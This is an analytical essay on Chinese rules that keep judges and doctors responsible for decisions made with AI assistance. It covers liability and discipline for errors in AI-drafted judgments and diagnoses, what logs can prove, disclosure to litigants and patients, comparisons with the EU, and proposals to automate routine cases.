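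Ding describes gross negligence as a failure so serious that ordinary attention, or even less, would have prevented the error. In the loan case, much depends on how visible the repayment was. If the borrower said at the hearing "I paid back 20,000 in March", and the judge then signed a draft stating that nothing had been repaid, even slight attention would have caught the error. If nobody mentioned the transfer, missing it on page 212 looks more like ordinary negligence.

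The 2015 opinions also require the judge in charge of a case before a panel to review all the evidence that the parties submit and make notes on the file. A judge who reads only the AI summary has arguably broken this rule, even if the summary is accurate. The SPC did not include the same duty in its list for judges who sit alone, although they bear full responsibility for the facts and hear many loan cases.

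The table applies the 2015 opinions, as Ding interprets them, to different versions of the loan case.

| What happened | Likely result for the judge |
|---|---|
| The appeal court corrects the amount | No "wrong case" responsibility, since only a retrial can establish a wrong case |
| A retrial corrects it; nobody had mentioned the transfer on page 212 | Probably ordinary negligence, below the threshold |
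| A retrial corrects it; the borrower had raised the repayment in court and lost a business by paying | Possibly gross negligence with serious consequences |
| The borrower first produces the bank record at the retrial | Exempt, because new evidence changed the ruling |
| The AI draft misdescribes the repayment, but the amount ordered is right | Probably none, because the result is not wrong |

In most of these versions the judge avoids the heavier penalties, and a loss of 20,000 yuan might not count as "serious" in any of them. Ding argues that judges should still answer for lesser breaches of their duties. Zhou Changjun (2016), a law professor at Shandong University, criticised the opinions for leaving the standard of accountability unclear and called for a separate law on disciplining judges.

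There is a good reason for the high threshold. Judges often have to decide between conflicting accounts, and critics of wrong-case responsibility, as Ding reports, object that judges would send hard cases to their superiors for protection if every reversal led to punishment. But this reason applies less well to a judge who did not check a summary against the bank records, because opening them requires no difficult judgement.

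### From complaint to penalty

Under the SPC's 2021 rules on disciplining judges, the judge's own court investigates and can drop the case or, for a minor breach, give the judge a warning talk. It sends anything more serious to a discipline committee, which for most judges is a provincial one. At least half the committee's members are judges, and the others include legislators, scholars, prosecutors and lawyers.

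The committee normally holds a hearing at which investigators present evidence and the judge can reply. It needs a two-thirds majority to find intent, gross negligence, ordinary negligence or no breach. The judge's court then chooses the penalty, which may be a delayed promotion, a transfer away from trial work or dismissal.

A judge could argue before the committee that the court supplied the software, tested it and encouraged staff to use it. The specific exemptions in the 2015 opinions cover matters such as reasonable disagreement over the law, new evidence and changes in policy, but none of these points. The argument would have to fit under the general exemption for judges who performed their duties lawfully. It would be stronger if the software had hidden the page with the transfer than if the judge had never opened the file.

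Responsibility also depends on who else took part in the decision. Panel members share it. If the adjudication committee decides a case, the panel is responsible for the facts it reported, including any important omission in an AI summary it passed on. Court leaders are responsible if they neglect their supervisory duties intentionally or through gross negligence.

When a judge's assistant drafts a judgment, the assistant shares responsibility for any mistakes with the judge who should have checked it. Software can't be held responsible, so when a court replaces the assistant's draft with a model's, the judge may bear more of the responsibility for the same mistake.

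The borrower could sue the software supplier, but would have to prove that the supplier was at fault and that its fault caused the loss. The supplier's obvious defence is that a judge was supposed to check the draft and made the ruling. The court might have a better claim under its contract with the supplier, though it would probably have to show that the software performed worse than promised.

### The nodule in the left lung

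A hospital patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis has someone to sue. In the earlier example of the 58-year-old man with a persistent cough, the software marks two spots in his right lung but misses a nine-millimetre nodule in the left, for which it writes "no abnormality". The radiologist accepts this finding and signs the report. Fourteen months later, another scan shows that the nodule was a tumour and that the cancer has spread.

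A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis sues the hospital, because Article 1218 of the Civil Code makes medical institutions liable for harm to patients when the institution or its staff are at fault. The radiologist does not owe the patient compensation directly. After paying, the hospital can recover money from an employee under the general rule for employers, but only for intent or gross negligence. That threshold is close to the one for disciplining a judge, but it does not affect the patient's compensation.

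The main dispute would be over Article 1221, which requires medical staff to meet the duty of care that fits the standard of medicine at the time. Experts would look at the original scan and consider whether a competent radiologist should have seen the nodule. If it was easy to see, the hospital is at fault and can't avoid liability by blaming the software. If many careful radiologists would have missed it, the hospital may not be at fault.

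Relying on approved software is not negligent in itself, and using it as intended is normal practice in many hospitals. A doctor is negligent when they let the software replace their own reading of the scan. A radiologist who accepted every answer from the software might miss fewer tumours over a year than a colleague who worked alone, and still lose a case over one obvious tumour, because courts judge the reading of that scan rather than the doctor's average accuracy.

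The standard of care may also rise as AI spreads. If nearly every hospital has software that finds nodules of this size, a patient could argue that a hospital without it fell below the standard of the time. The SPC's 2017 interpretation on medical injury cases lets judges consider local conditions and the qualifications of the institution and its staff, so a township clinic would not have to match a hospital in Shanghai. But the lack of a specialist becomes a weaker excuse once the clinic has the software.

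The patient must also show that the delay harmed him. If his losses come to one million yuan and the experts conclude that the missed nodule and the cancer contributed equally, the hospital might pay about 500,000. If the cancer had already spread before the first scan, the hospital might pay little or nothing, even if the scan was read very carelessly.

### When a court presumes fault

Proving fault is hard for a patient who can't read a CT scan. Article 1222 helps by presuming fault if the hospital broke rules on diagnosis and treatment, hid or refused to hand over the medical records, or lost, forged or unlawfully destroyed them. A hospital that issued an AI reading with no doctor's review would probably trigger the presumption.

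The NHC weakened this protection when it repealed its 2017 standard on diagnostic AI. Before the repeal, a patient could point to a breach of the two-doctor rule if a hospital had let one junior doctor sign. Now the patient has to show that the review was careless.

It is also unclear whether the software's log is a medical record. The Civil Code includes doctors' orders, test reports and nursing notes among its examples of records, but not software output. If the hospital keeps the signed report and deletes what the software marked, the patient can argue that the hospital destroyed a record. The hospital will answer that the report is the record and the marks were only for reference.

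### When the software is defective

Under Article 1223, a patient harmed by a defective drug or medical device can claim from the maker or the hospital without proving that any doctor was careless. A hospital that pays can then recover the money from the maker. China already regulates some AI products as medical devices. *人工智能医疗中的法律风险防范* (Yang Jinming et al., 2025) notes that the 277 innovative devices approved by July 2024 included several that use AI.

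But a wrong answer doesn't prove a defect. Suppose the regulator approved the software on evidence that it finds 95 out of 100 nodules of this size. The man may have had one of the five it was expected to miss. He would have a much better claim if the software found only 70 out of 100 on the hospital's older scanner and the maker had not warned the hospital.

Makers are also not liable under the Product Quality Law if the defect did not exist when they put the product into circulation, or if nobody could have discovered it with the science of the time. Software that changes every few months complicates the first defence, because the court must decide which version to examine. If makers discover a defect after the sale, the Civil Code requires them to act, for example by warning users or recalling the product.

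A general-purpose chatbot is harder to fit into these rules. If a doctor asks DeepSeek about the cough and follows a bad answer, the patient may struggle to show that the chatbot is a medical device. If he can't, he would have to prove that its developer was at fault, and the developer could say that it never offered the chatbot for diagnosis. The claim against the hospital would be much simpler.

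Often the doctor and the software will both have failed. Yang and colleagues propose that the hospital and the supplier should first be jointly liable to the patient, then divide the cost according to fault, with an expert body's help. The SPC's 2017 interpretation already allows joint liability when a defective medical product and careless treatment cause the same harm. Suppose the losses are 600,000 yuan and the maker's share is 30%. The patient can collect the whole sum from the hospital, which must then seek 180,000 yuan from the maker. If the maker has gone bankrupt, the hospital bears that loss, not the patient.

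### The doctor who overruled a correct warning

If the software marked the nodule in the left lung and the radiologist dismissed it as a blood vessel, the patient has no claim against the software's maker, because the software worked. Experts still apply the same legal test to the hospital, asking whether a competent radiologist could have made that mistake. But the case looks worse for the doctor because the software had marked the exact spot.

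Ignoring a correct warning is not always negligent. In the earlier village clinic example, five out of six flags were wrong, so a doctor who dismissed one was usually right. After a patient falls ill, it is easy to focus on the flag that was correct and forget the other five. A fair expert would look at the scan without knowing the outcome and ask whether the radiologist had a sensible reason to reject the flag. A short note of that reason, such as "continuous with vessel on the next image", would help the radiologist a lot.

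Doctors have an incentive to agree with the software. A radiologist who accepts a wrong reading can say that an approved tool also missed the nodule, but one who rejects a correct reading has to explain the decision alone. Cautious doctors may respond by ordering another scan for every spot the software marks. This protects the doctors, but it exposes some patients to needless tests and weakens the independent judgement that the reference-only rule depends on. Courts could reduce the incentive by refusing to accept agreement with the software as a defence when the doctor did not look at the scan.

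### Does the SPC's new guidance cover medical AI?

The SPC issued its opinions on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. The outline it gave at the time contains no rule specifically for medicine. According to China Youth Daily, Articles 3 to 11 deal with harm caused by AI, including deepfakes, misuse of personal information, defective AI products and car accidents. Articles 12 to 16 cover intellectual property, and the rest mostly concern procedure, crime and the courts' own work. Tao Kaiyuan, a vice-president of the SPC, said the opinions could not cover every type of AI case.

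The general rules could still affect a medical case. Article 3 makes fault the default basis of liability unless a law provides otherwise. People's Daily reports that the aim was to avoid burdening a young industry with too much liability. The default does not override the Civil Code's medical rules, which are laws and rank above SPC opinions. It matters most where those rules do not apply, as with the general-purpose chatbot.

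In *规则转译* (2026), Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, writes that courts assessing fault should consider the setting, the system's autonomy and transparency, the risks, and whether the technology to prevent the harm existed. For defective AI products, they should also consider how much control the user had. Both sets of factors could help a supplier whose product always leaves the last step to a doctor or judge. The more firmly the reference-only rule puts that person in charge, the more easily the supplier can say that the person should have caught the error.

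Sun distinguishes physical products such as self-driving cars, which can injure people directly, from generative AI, which mainly produces information. Diagnostic software produces only information, but a patient can die if a doctor believes a wrong diagnosis, so it does not fit neatly into either category.

The SPC went further for cars: if a driver-assistance system and a careless driver both contribute to a crash, the victim may claim from the driver and the maker or seller together. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua University, explained the rule in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). Each side pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the shares are unclear. A radiologist using software is in a rather similar position to that driver, but the patient already has a stronger right under the 2017 interpretation because the hospital can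 owe the whole amount.

The opinions also protect providers of generative AI who act promptly after a complaint. If a chatbot produces content that damages someone's reputation, for example, the provider becomes liable if it learns of this and doesn't take timely action. According to Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026), the SPC's reason is that providers can't foresee what users will type or review every result. This approach makes sense for a false rumour that stays online, but it is of little use to a patient, who can't complain about a wrong diagnosis until someone has discovered it.

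### The moral crumple zone

A provider's inability to review every AI answer counts in its favour. Hospitals and courts can't carefully recheck every answer either, and Yang and colleagues point out that doing so would remove much of the gain in efficiency. Yet the judge or doctor is responsible for each one.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of arrangement a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system at that person's expense. One of its examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. They received much of the blame, although years of automation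 had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

The idea applies only if the person had little real control, which depends partly on how much time they had. A radiologist who reads 80 chest scans a day, each with 300 images, would have 1.2 seconds per image in an eight-hour shift. The judge in the loan case would need five hours to read 300 pages at a minute per page. In 2025 Shenzhen's judges had roughly 2.7 hours for an average case, including the hearing. Many files are shorter, but a judge with this one could hardly read all of it without falling behind.

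The Civil Code spares the radiologist the worst of the problem by making the hospital pay the compensation. The hospital chose the software, set the workload and profits from the speed, and having to pay gives it a reason to allow enough time for review. The radiologist may still suffer professionally, and some hospitals will find it easier to criticise a doctor than to reduce the number of scans. Elish's idea fits better where the reviewer has neither time nor a strong employer, as with a village doctor who runs a clinic alone and may have to pay personally.

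The crumple zone comparison fits the court case less well. The judge is closest to the decision and is responsible for it on paper, while the supplier and the managers who set the workload are mostly out of reach. But the judge often goes unpunished too, because the threshold for punishment is high. Unlike passengers protected by a car's crumple zone, the borrower then bears any harm that an appeal or retrial can't undo.

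There is still a good argument for holding the judge responsible. Only the judge has the case file, the power to question the parties and the final say, while the software's supplier may never know that this borrower exists. If judges could blame the software, they would have less reason to open the bank records. But holding judges responsible can make them check more carefully only if they have time to do so.

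Officials have been more openly tolerant of mistakes by the AI industry. In *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*, Dang (2026) reports that the SPC's president told the legislature in March that courts had "accurately grasped the 'margin for error'" in technological innovation. But according to People's Court Daily, the SPC's newspaper, the court's adjudication committee discussed the September opinions before their release and wanted developers and providers to take more responsibility for safety.

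### What a log can prove

A detailed log would help show whether a reviewer was careless or could not have caught the error. If the court's system showed that the judge opened the summary at 9:02, never opened the bank records and accepted the draft at 9:09, that would be strong evidence of negligence. If it showed that the judge searched the file for repayments and the software returned nothing, that would suggest the supplier was at fault. In the hospital, a log could show whether the software marked the nodule, which version was running, and whether the radiologist looked at the left lung before or after reading "no abnormality".

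Logs of how long a page or image was open are imperfect evidence of what someone reviewed. An image can be on the screen while the doctor looks elsewhere, and a judge may have read a paper copy. People who know that the system measures time may leave pages open to appear careful. The records also cover only one case, so someone would have to compare hundreds of cases to show that a hospital gives all its radiologists too little time.

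The party who needs the log usually doesn't have it. The September opinions allow courts investigating a car accident to demand complete driving records from whoever controls the data, CCTV reported. In copyright disputes, a developer who denies infringement must produce evidence about how it trained and ran its model. The SPC announced no matching rule for diagnostic software. A patient can ask the court to obtain the software's log, but the maker may say that the log is a trade secret or that it never kept one. Extending the car rule to diagnostic software would be an obvious improvement.

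A judge facing discipline may inspect and copy the case materials, but the 2021 rules do not specify whether these include the software's log. They should include it, because a judge can hardly show that a summary was misleading once the court has replaced it with a corrected version.

### What outsiders can see

The public might never learn of even a serious AI error in a court case. The 2021 rules require a court to put a disciplinary decision in the judge's personnel file but not to publish it, so a court could privately punish a judge for relying on AI. A retrial judgment may be public, but it will probably state only that the first court overlooked a repayment.

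Court judgments in medical cases can leave out the role of AI in the same way. If experts agree that the nodule was obvious, the court can find the hospital at fault without mentioning what the software showed. Searching published judgments for "artificial intelligence" would then miss the case.

The better-known rulings on AI errors involve AI providers. People's Court Daily mentions two. The provider in China's first case over an AI hallucination was not held liable, but another provider was held liable after its AI invented a criminal charge. Neither ruling settles what a judge or doctor must do before relying on an AI answer.

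Litigants and patients may not know that AI was used, and so may not know they could question its answer. The SPC's 2022 Opinions give litigants no right to be told when a court uses AI. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) notes that China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. But those rules are aimed at online services, and a judgment that a judge has revised and signed would probably not carry a label.

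Patients are slightly better placed. Under Article 1219 of the Civil Code, medical staff must explain a patient's condition and treatment. For surgery and for special examinations or treatment, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and get clear consent. A routine CT with AI running in the background probably does not count as a special examination. The 2026 guidelines on imaging research support a right to know about AI, but they are not binding. Patients can request a copy of their medical records, but this will help only if the hospital included the software's findings.

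Published judgments would give outsiders another way to look for errors. Yicai gives the number that courts put online each year.

| Year | Judgments published (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 |
| 2021 | 14.9 |
| 2022 | 10.4 |
| 2023 | 5.0 |
| 2024 | 9.7 |
| 2025 | 11.0 |

The number fell by 74% in three years and has since more than doubled, but in 2025 it was still 57% of the 2020 figure. It equaled about 30% of the 36.2 million cases the courts concluded that year. The comparison is rough because the total includes enforcement cases and others that courts would not normally publish in full.

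While the public archive was shrinking, the SPC built a separate national database of judgments, which opened in January 2024. Only court staff can search it, through the courts' internal network. Judges and the courts' AI developers may therefore be able to study far more judgments than the lawyers and academics who might find errors in those judgments.

Yicai cites a survey of Chinese internet users in which fewer than one in five were willing to trust LLMs in the justice system. Better disclosure of AI errors might lower that figure at first, since people would hear about more mistakes, but it would also show them how often appeals and retrials correct those mistakes. The SPC could start by requiring each retrial judgment that corrects a factual error to state whether software wrote the mistaken passage. Researchers could then count such errors without access to judges' personnel files.

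## Why China keeps the decision with a person in both sectors

Officials who defend the reference-only rule mostly cite responsibility, quality and safety. Some scholars add that the SPC wants control over judges, and the ban on AI prescriptions seems to respond to abuses by companies that sell drugs. These reasons could all be true, but each would lead to a slightly different rule. If AI errors were the main worry, for example, China could let a system decide once it made fewer errors than people.

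### A person who can answer for the decision

At a national conference on 16 November 2026, the SPC told courts that the judge must bear judicial responsibility because a person is always the one acting when a court uses AI. Zhuang Yiqiang, a former secretary of the Chinese Hospital Association, gave Global Times a similar reason for the ban on AI prescribing. If AI could prescribe, he said, it would be hard to decide who should be held responsible for an accident.

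This reason does not depend on how good AI is, so it fits a court rule that applies however far the technology advances. But it doesn't show that a person must make every decision, because an organisation can also take responsibility for its machines. Chinese hospitals already pay for their doctors' mistakes. JD Health told Yang Yuyun that if its AI made an obvious error in a basic consultation, the platform would take responsibility under its user agreement. A court could in principle compensate people for errors in automated rulings.

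Naming a person doesn't always settle who is responsible. Zhang Peng, a vice-president of Zhujiang Hospital, told Yang that the law is still unclear when a doctor relies too heavily on AI or the AI's error is hard to spot.

A better explanation for the permanent ban is that only certain people have the authority to decide. In *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, Chen Bing and Xu Qidi (2026), of Nankai University, argue that a judgment is an exercise of state power, and that its legitimacy depends on a lawful decision-maker, a lawful procedure, public reasons and accountability, as well as the right result. On this view, even a program that never made a mistake would have no authority to order a borrower to pay.

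Zhuang made the medical version of this argument, saying that an "AI doctor" is a machine and so cannot have the right to prescribe. This is partly circular, since the legislature decides who has that right and could change the law. Chen and Xu's version is stronger because they justify the restriction: a losing party can challenge the reasons of an official who must defend them. They also want judges to understand the basis of an AI suggestion, check the key facts and law, and reject the suggestion when necessary.

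### What AI doesn't know and gets wrong

Doctors often defend their role by citing what they know about the patient. Zhang Peng told Yang that software may lack the information that a patient has just had surgery, or that a nodule hasn't changed for three months but the patient has a family history of disease. Wang Lixiang, a former head of a military hospital's emergency department, told Global Times that patients without medical training can't describe their illnesses accurately, which makes diagnosis by AI alone less reliable.

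Judges also have to interpret incomplete facts. In a contract fraud case, the judge may have to infer whether the defendant ever meant to repay the money, partly from whether they put it into a real business or bought a new car. Shuai Yinan (2020), in *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度*, argues that AI assistance has particular trouble with complex, novel and high-profile cases.

These are good reasons to keep people in charge of difficult cases, but Article 5 also covers simple ones, such as a loan dispute in which the only question is how much the borrower still owes. Some of the missing knowledge is data that the software could be given, such as a hospital's surgical record. A judge who reads only an AI summary may have no more information about the borrower than the model does. Chen and Xu themselves reject the argument that people should keep control because they are "warmer" than machines.

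Two more general objections are that AI makes errors and that its reasoning is opaque. Chen and Xu warn that generative AI can invent laws, or cite real ones that don't apply in the relevant region or were not yet in force. Even when an AI's answer is right, a doctor may be unable to explain it to the patient. Zhu Shida, a deputy general manager of the genetics company BGI, told Yang that most AI products struggled to get registered as high-risk medical devices mainly because their reasoning was opaque.

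These objections explain why China wants people to check AI, but not why it wants AI in nearly all primary clinics by 2030. They are also getting weaker. Chen and Xu note that ChatGPT has passed the US bar exam and a Chinese legal model has passed the national law exam. IT之家's *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index as finding that several models now match or exceed human baselines on PhD-level science questions.

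A model that passes exams may still judge unfairly, and Hu and colleagues found in 2025 that newer models were not significantly fairer than older ones. But Article 5 would bar even a system that was fairer and more accurate than any judge from deciding a case, so the SPC must have had some reason besides AI's present faults, most likely authority and responsibility.

The health rules contain no such promise about future technology. The NHC has already dropped one strict standard for AI diagnosis, and it could loosen its rules on online care too, though letting AI diagnose alone would also require changing the law on doctors. At one of the SPC's November meetings on its draft opinions for the courts, a speaker asked for wording that would leave room for future uses of AI. The SPC did not report whether the speaker meant uses such as automated rulings.

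### Would the public accept an AI judge?

A 2025 survey of Chinese internet users found that fewer than 20% would trust the use of LLMs in the justice system. A research centre for the digital economy and legal innovation published the survey with other institutions. Yicai reported the result in June 2026 but did not give the number of respondents or the exact question, so "use in the justice system" could mean anything from transcribing a hearing to deciding a case. People who are not online may also have different views.

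Chinese people are much more positive about AI in general. IT之家 reports that in a survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, 72% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, and that in Stanford's report 84% were excited about AI products and services. The surveys had different respondents and questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between 72% and less than 20% is large enough to suggest that many people who like AI elsewhere don't want it in court.

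People may also object to some legal uses of AI much more than others. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) collects surveys mostly from the US and Britain. In one, 79% of lawyers used LLM tools. In another, 96% of legal professionals thought letting AI represent clients in court would go too far. A Chinese survey that asked separately about summaries, drafts and rulings would be far more useful to the SPC.

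The SPC cares about public acceptance. Its 2022 Opinions set a goal that society would generally accept its principles for judicial AI by 2030, and it told the November conference that AI should help persuade parties to accept judgments and stop litigating. A promise that a judge always decides may well reassure people, however little time the judge spends on the file. But a court that mainly wanted to earn their trust would also tell litigants when it had used AI, which the Opinions do not require.

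### Data security and control over judges

Data security appears in almost every official text on judicial AI. The SPC told the November conference to classify and protect court data, keep it confidential and control its use. This explains why the SPC wants AI to run on the courts' internal network, but not why a judge must decide. Having a judge decide does not prevent leaks, and a secure system could issue rulings without leaking data. Zheng's proposal to give technology companies specific data security duties addresses the risk more directly.

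Control over judges is a better explanation. Officials speak openly of supervision but present it as a way to ensure quality and responsibility. Scholars such as Papagianneas and Junius infer that tighter control is part of the purpose. At the November conference, the SPC told courts to build supervision into every stage of AI use and to hold court leaders to their supervisory duties. It also wanted courts to use their data for "penetrating" analysis of the quality and efficiency of trials. Shuai had already described AI systems in 2020 as a way to guide and supervise judges' work.

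A human judge fits easily into this hierarchy because court leaders can question or discipline them. But if the SPC wanted only control, it could have one model in Beijing decide every case, which would probably produce more uniform rulings than 127,000 judges. The SPC may not want to give engineers that much power. A single model might also make it harder for court leaders to handle a politically sensitive case differently from the rest. These are guesses, since no official has given them as reasons for the rule.

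Health officials want to use AI to supervise doctors too. Gan Ge (2026), who heads the NHC's hospital management institute, suggests in *推动人工智能更好赋能卫生健康治理* that AI could detect abnormal patterns of treatment and unreasonable use of drugs. Gan would also require professional review before regulators reach important conclusions, and ways to object and correct mistakes. In effect, this would extend the reference-only rule to the people who supervise doctors. Supervision does little to explain why doctors must make the diagnosis, since the NHC could also inspect automated clinics.

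### Protecting patients and the insurance fund

AI's general faults explain the prescription ban least well, because the NHC lets AI suggest a diagnosis, where a mistake can be just as dangerous. The seller's financial incentive explains the ban better. On platforms where customers choose the drug first, the company profits from each sale and so has a reason to make its software approve their choice. This also explains why the explicit ban covers online care, where the same company may run the consultation and sell the drug, but not in-person consultations.

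The experts who defended the ban in Global Times gave other reasons. Wang said that prescription drugs can cause serious side effects or dependence, so patients need a doctor's guidance on dose and timing. Neither he nor Zhuang mentioned the public insurance fund. That motive is an inference from the insurance authority's role in Hunan's notice.

Preventing sales abuses doesn't fully explain the ban either, because the ban also covers internet hospitals that earn nothing from drugs. The NHC could have banned AI prescribing only where the prescriber has a financial link to the seller, but companies can hide such links, and a flat ban spares inspectors from tracing them. The court rule has no similar explanation, since courts don't have customers who pick a judgment and then ask for the reasons.

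### Courts and hospitals compared

| | Courts | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge, panel or adjudication committee | A doctor, including village doctors within their limits |
| Banned outright | AI ruling in place of a judge | Online, AI replacing a doctor or automatically generating a prescription |
| How binding | SPC opinions, with no penalties of their own | The law on doctors, plus NHC rules that officials enforce through licences |
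| Who supervises | Court leaders and higher courts | Health officials, with drug and insurance regulators for prescriptions |
| Is the person told about AI? | No right under the 2022 Opinions | Non-binding research guidelines support a right to know |
| Evidence of quality | Mainly courts' own figures on appeals and reversals | Hospitals' own figures, plus experiments that count doctors' errors |

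AI may draft a judgment for a judge to sign but not a prescription for an online doctor to sign, partly because of money and partly because of the form of the two documents. A prescription contains little besides the decision on drug, dose and duration. If software fills those in, it has made the decision before the doctor sees the form. A judge can decide that a borrower owes 180,000 yuan and then have AI draft several pages explaining why. This distinction is weaker if the judge relied on an AI summary to reach that figure.

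Hospitals have stricter outside supervision because they are separate from the bodies that license them, and some have commercial partners. The Supreme People's Court, by contrast, writes the reference-only rule for courts, manages their national platform and develops the AI. It can change judges' behaviour through both software and policy, but no outside regulator reviews its choices.

Evidence is easier to collect in medicine than in sentencing because a later test can often show whether a diagnosis was right. For example, a biopsy can confirm that a nodule was cancer. Courts have no equivalent test for whether a 20-month sentence was right.

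Patients are closer than litigants to having a right to know about AI, probably because doctors already have to explain treatment and obtain consent. Litigants traditionally rely on the written reasons and an appeal. At an SPC seminar reported in China Daily's *Experts stress key role of AI in judicial field* (2026), Huang Meiling of the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law said that parties should also know what part AI played and be able to challenge unreliable output. Chen and Xu would make disclosure depend on how much AI affected the case, on confidentiality and on procedural rules. Courts would then not have to give notice every time they used AI for a transcript, but they would have to judge how much their own software had influenced the case.

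### The European Union's approach

The European Union regulates judicial AI mainly through duties on the systems' suppliers and users. Its AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, but generally not if they do purely administrative work. High-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, including measures against automation bias. According to Chen and Xu, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and most of its rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties, including those for justice, to 2 December 2027. The Act's preamble states that people must make the final decision in court, whereas the SPC put this in the main text of its Opinions and added that no advance in technology would change it. But the Opinions are policy, and the SPC acknowledged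 in September 2026 that China still had no dedicated AI law. China is therefore unusually firm that a person must decide, but much less specific about what standards a system must be shown to meet before judges use it.

### Should AI decide routine matters?

*人工智能司法应用法律风险及法治应对*, a Chinese law article, proposes that courts experiment with giving AI some weight in decisions while judges remain responsible. Zhang and Xu would divide judicial tasks by type, using AI for standardised work because it is consistent and leaving tasks where values matter to people. Neither proposal would hand whole cases to AI, but together they suggest how limited delegation might work.

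Suppose a lender claims 8,000 yuan and files the contract and bank records. The borrower receives the claim and doesn't dispute it. Software checks the documents, calculates the interest and issues an order, which takes effect unless the borrower asks for a judge within 15 days. China already has a similar procedure, the payment order. A court can issue one on a creditor's application, and the debtor can stop it with a valid written objection. The main change would be to let software issue the order.

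If software decided undisputed loan cases, lenders and borrowers would get an answer sooner, and judges could spend more time on disputed ones. A judge's review might not add much. The Korean doctors in the ear experiment would have made fewer errors if they had accepted every answer from the software, and the same could be true of judges checking interest calculations. The medical equivalent would be to let software renew repeat prescriptions.

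Chen and Xu reply that nobody can cleanly separate routine work from judgment, since even sorting cases or summarising evidence affects what the judge notices. They would look at an output's legal effect and require meaningful human review whenever it substantially affects someone's rights, as the 8,000-yuan order clearly does. The borrower may have said nothing because the claim went to an old address, or because they didn't understand it. If they had repaid 2,000 yuan in cash, the case would look routine only because the software had no record of the payment.

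Delegating decisions to AI might also save less time than supporters expect. If a quarter of the 4.79 million loan cases concluded in 2025 were undisputed, and each took a judge 30 minutes to check after AI had prepared it, automating the decision would save about 600,000 hours a year, the work of 300 full-time judges or about 0.2% of China's judges. Most of the saving comes from having AI prepare the case, which the SPC already allows.

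In *以智能协同提升健康服务整体效能*, Wang Fan (2026) divides medical work similarly. Wang would use more AI to organise documents when the process is fairly standard and the risk is manageable, and leave complex conditions and important treatment choices to medical staff. Staff would need the information and the power to object and take over, and hospitals would need spare capacity in case they had to switch a model off. Doctors could then have more time for patients and still make all the decisions about them.

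The reply to delegation is convincing only if a person actually reviews the decision. An openly automated order could protect the borrower better than one a judge signs after 30 seconds, if the borrower can reach a judge easily and for free. The SPC could test this by having software decide a sample of undisputed loan cases in secret while judges decide them as usual. Only the judges' rulings would take effect, so the test would not break Article 5. A second group of judges could then check both sets of decisions against the full files.
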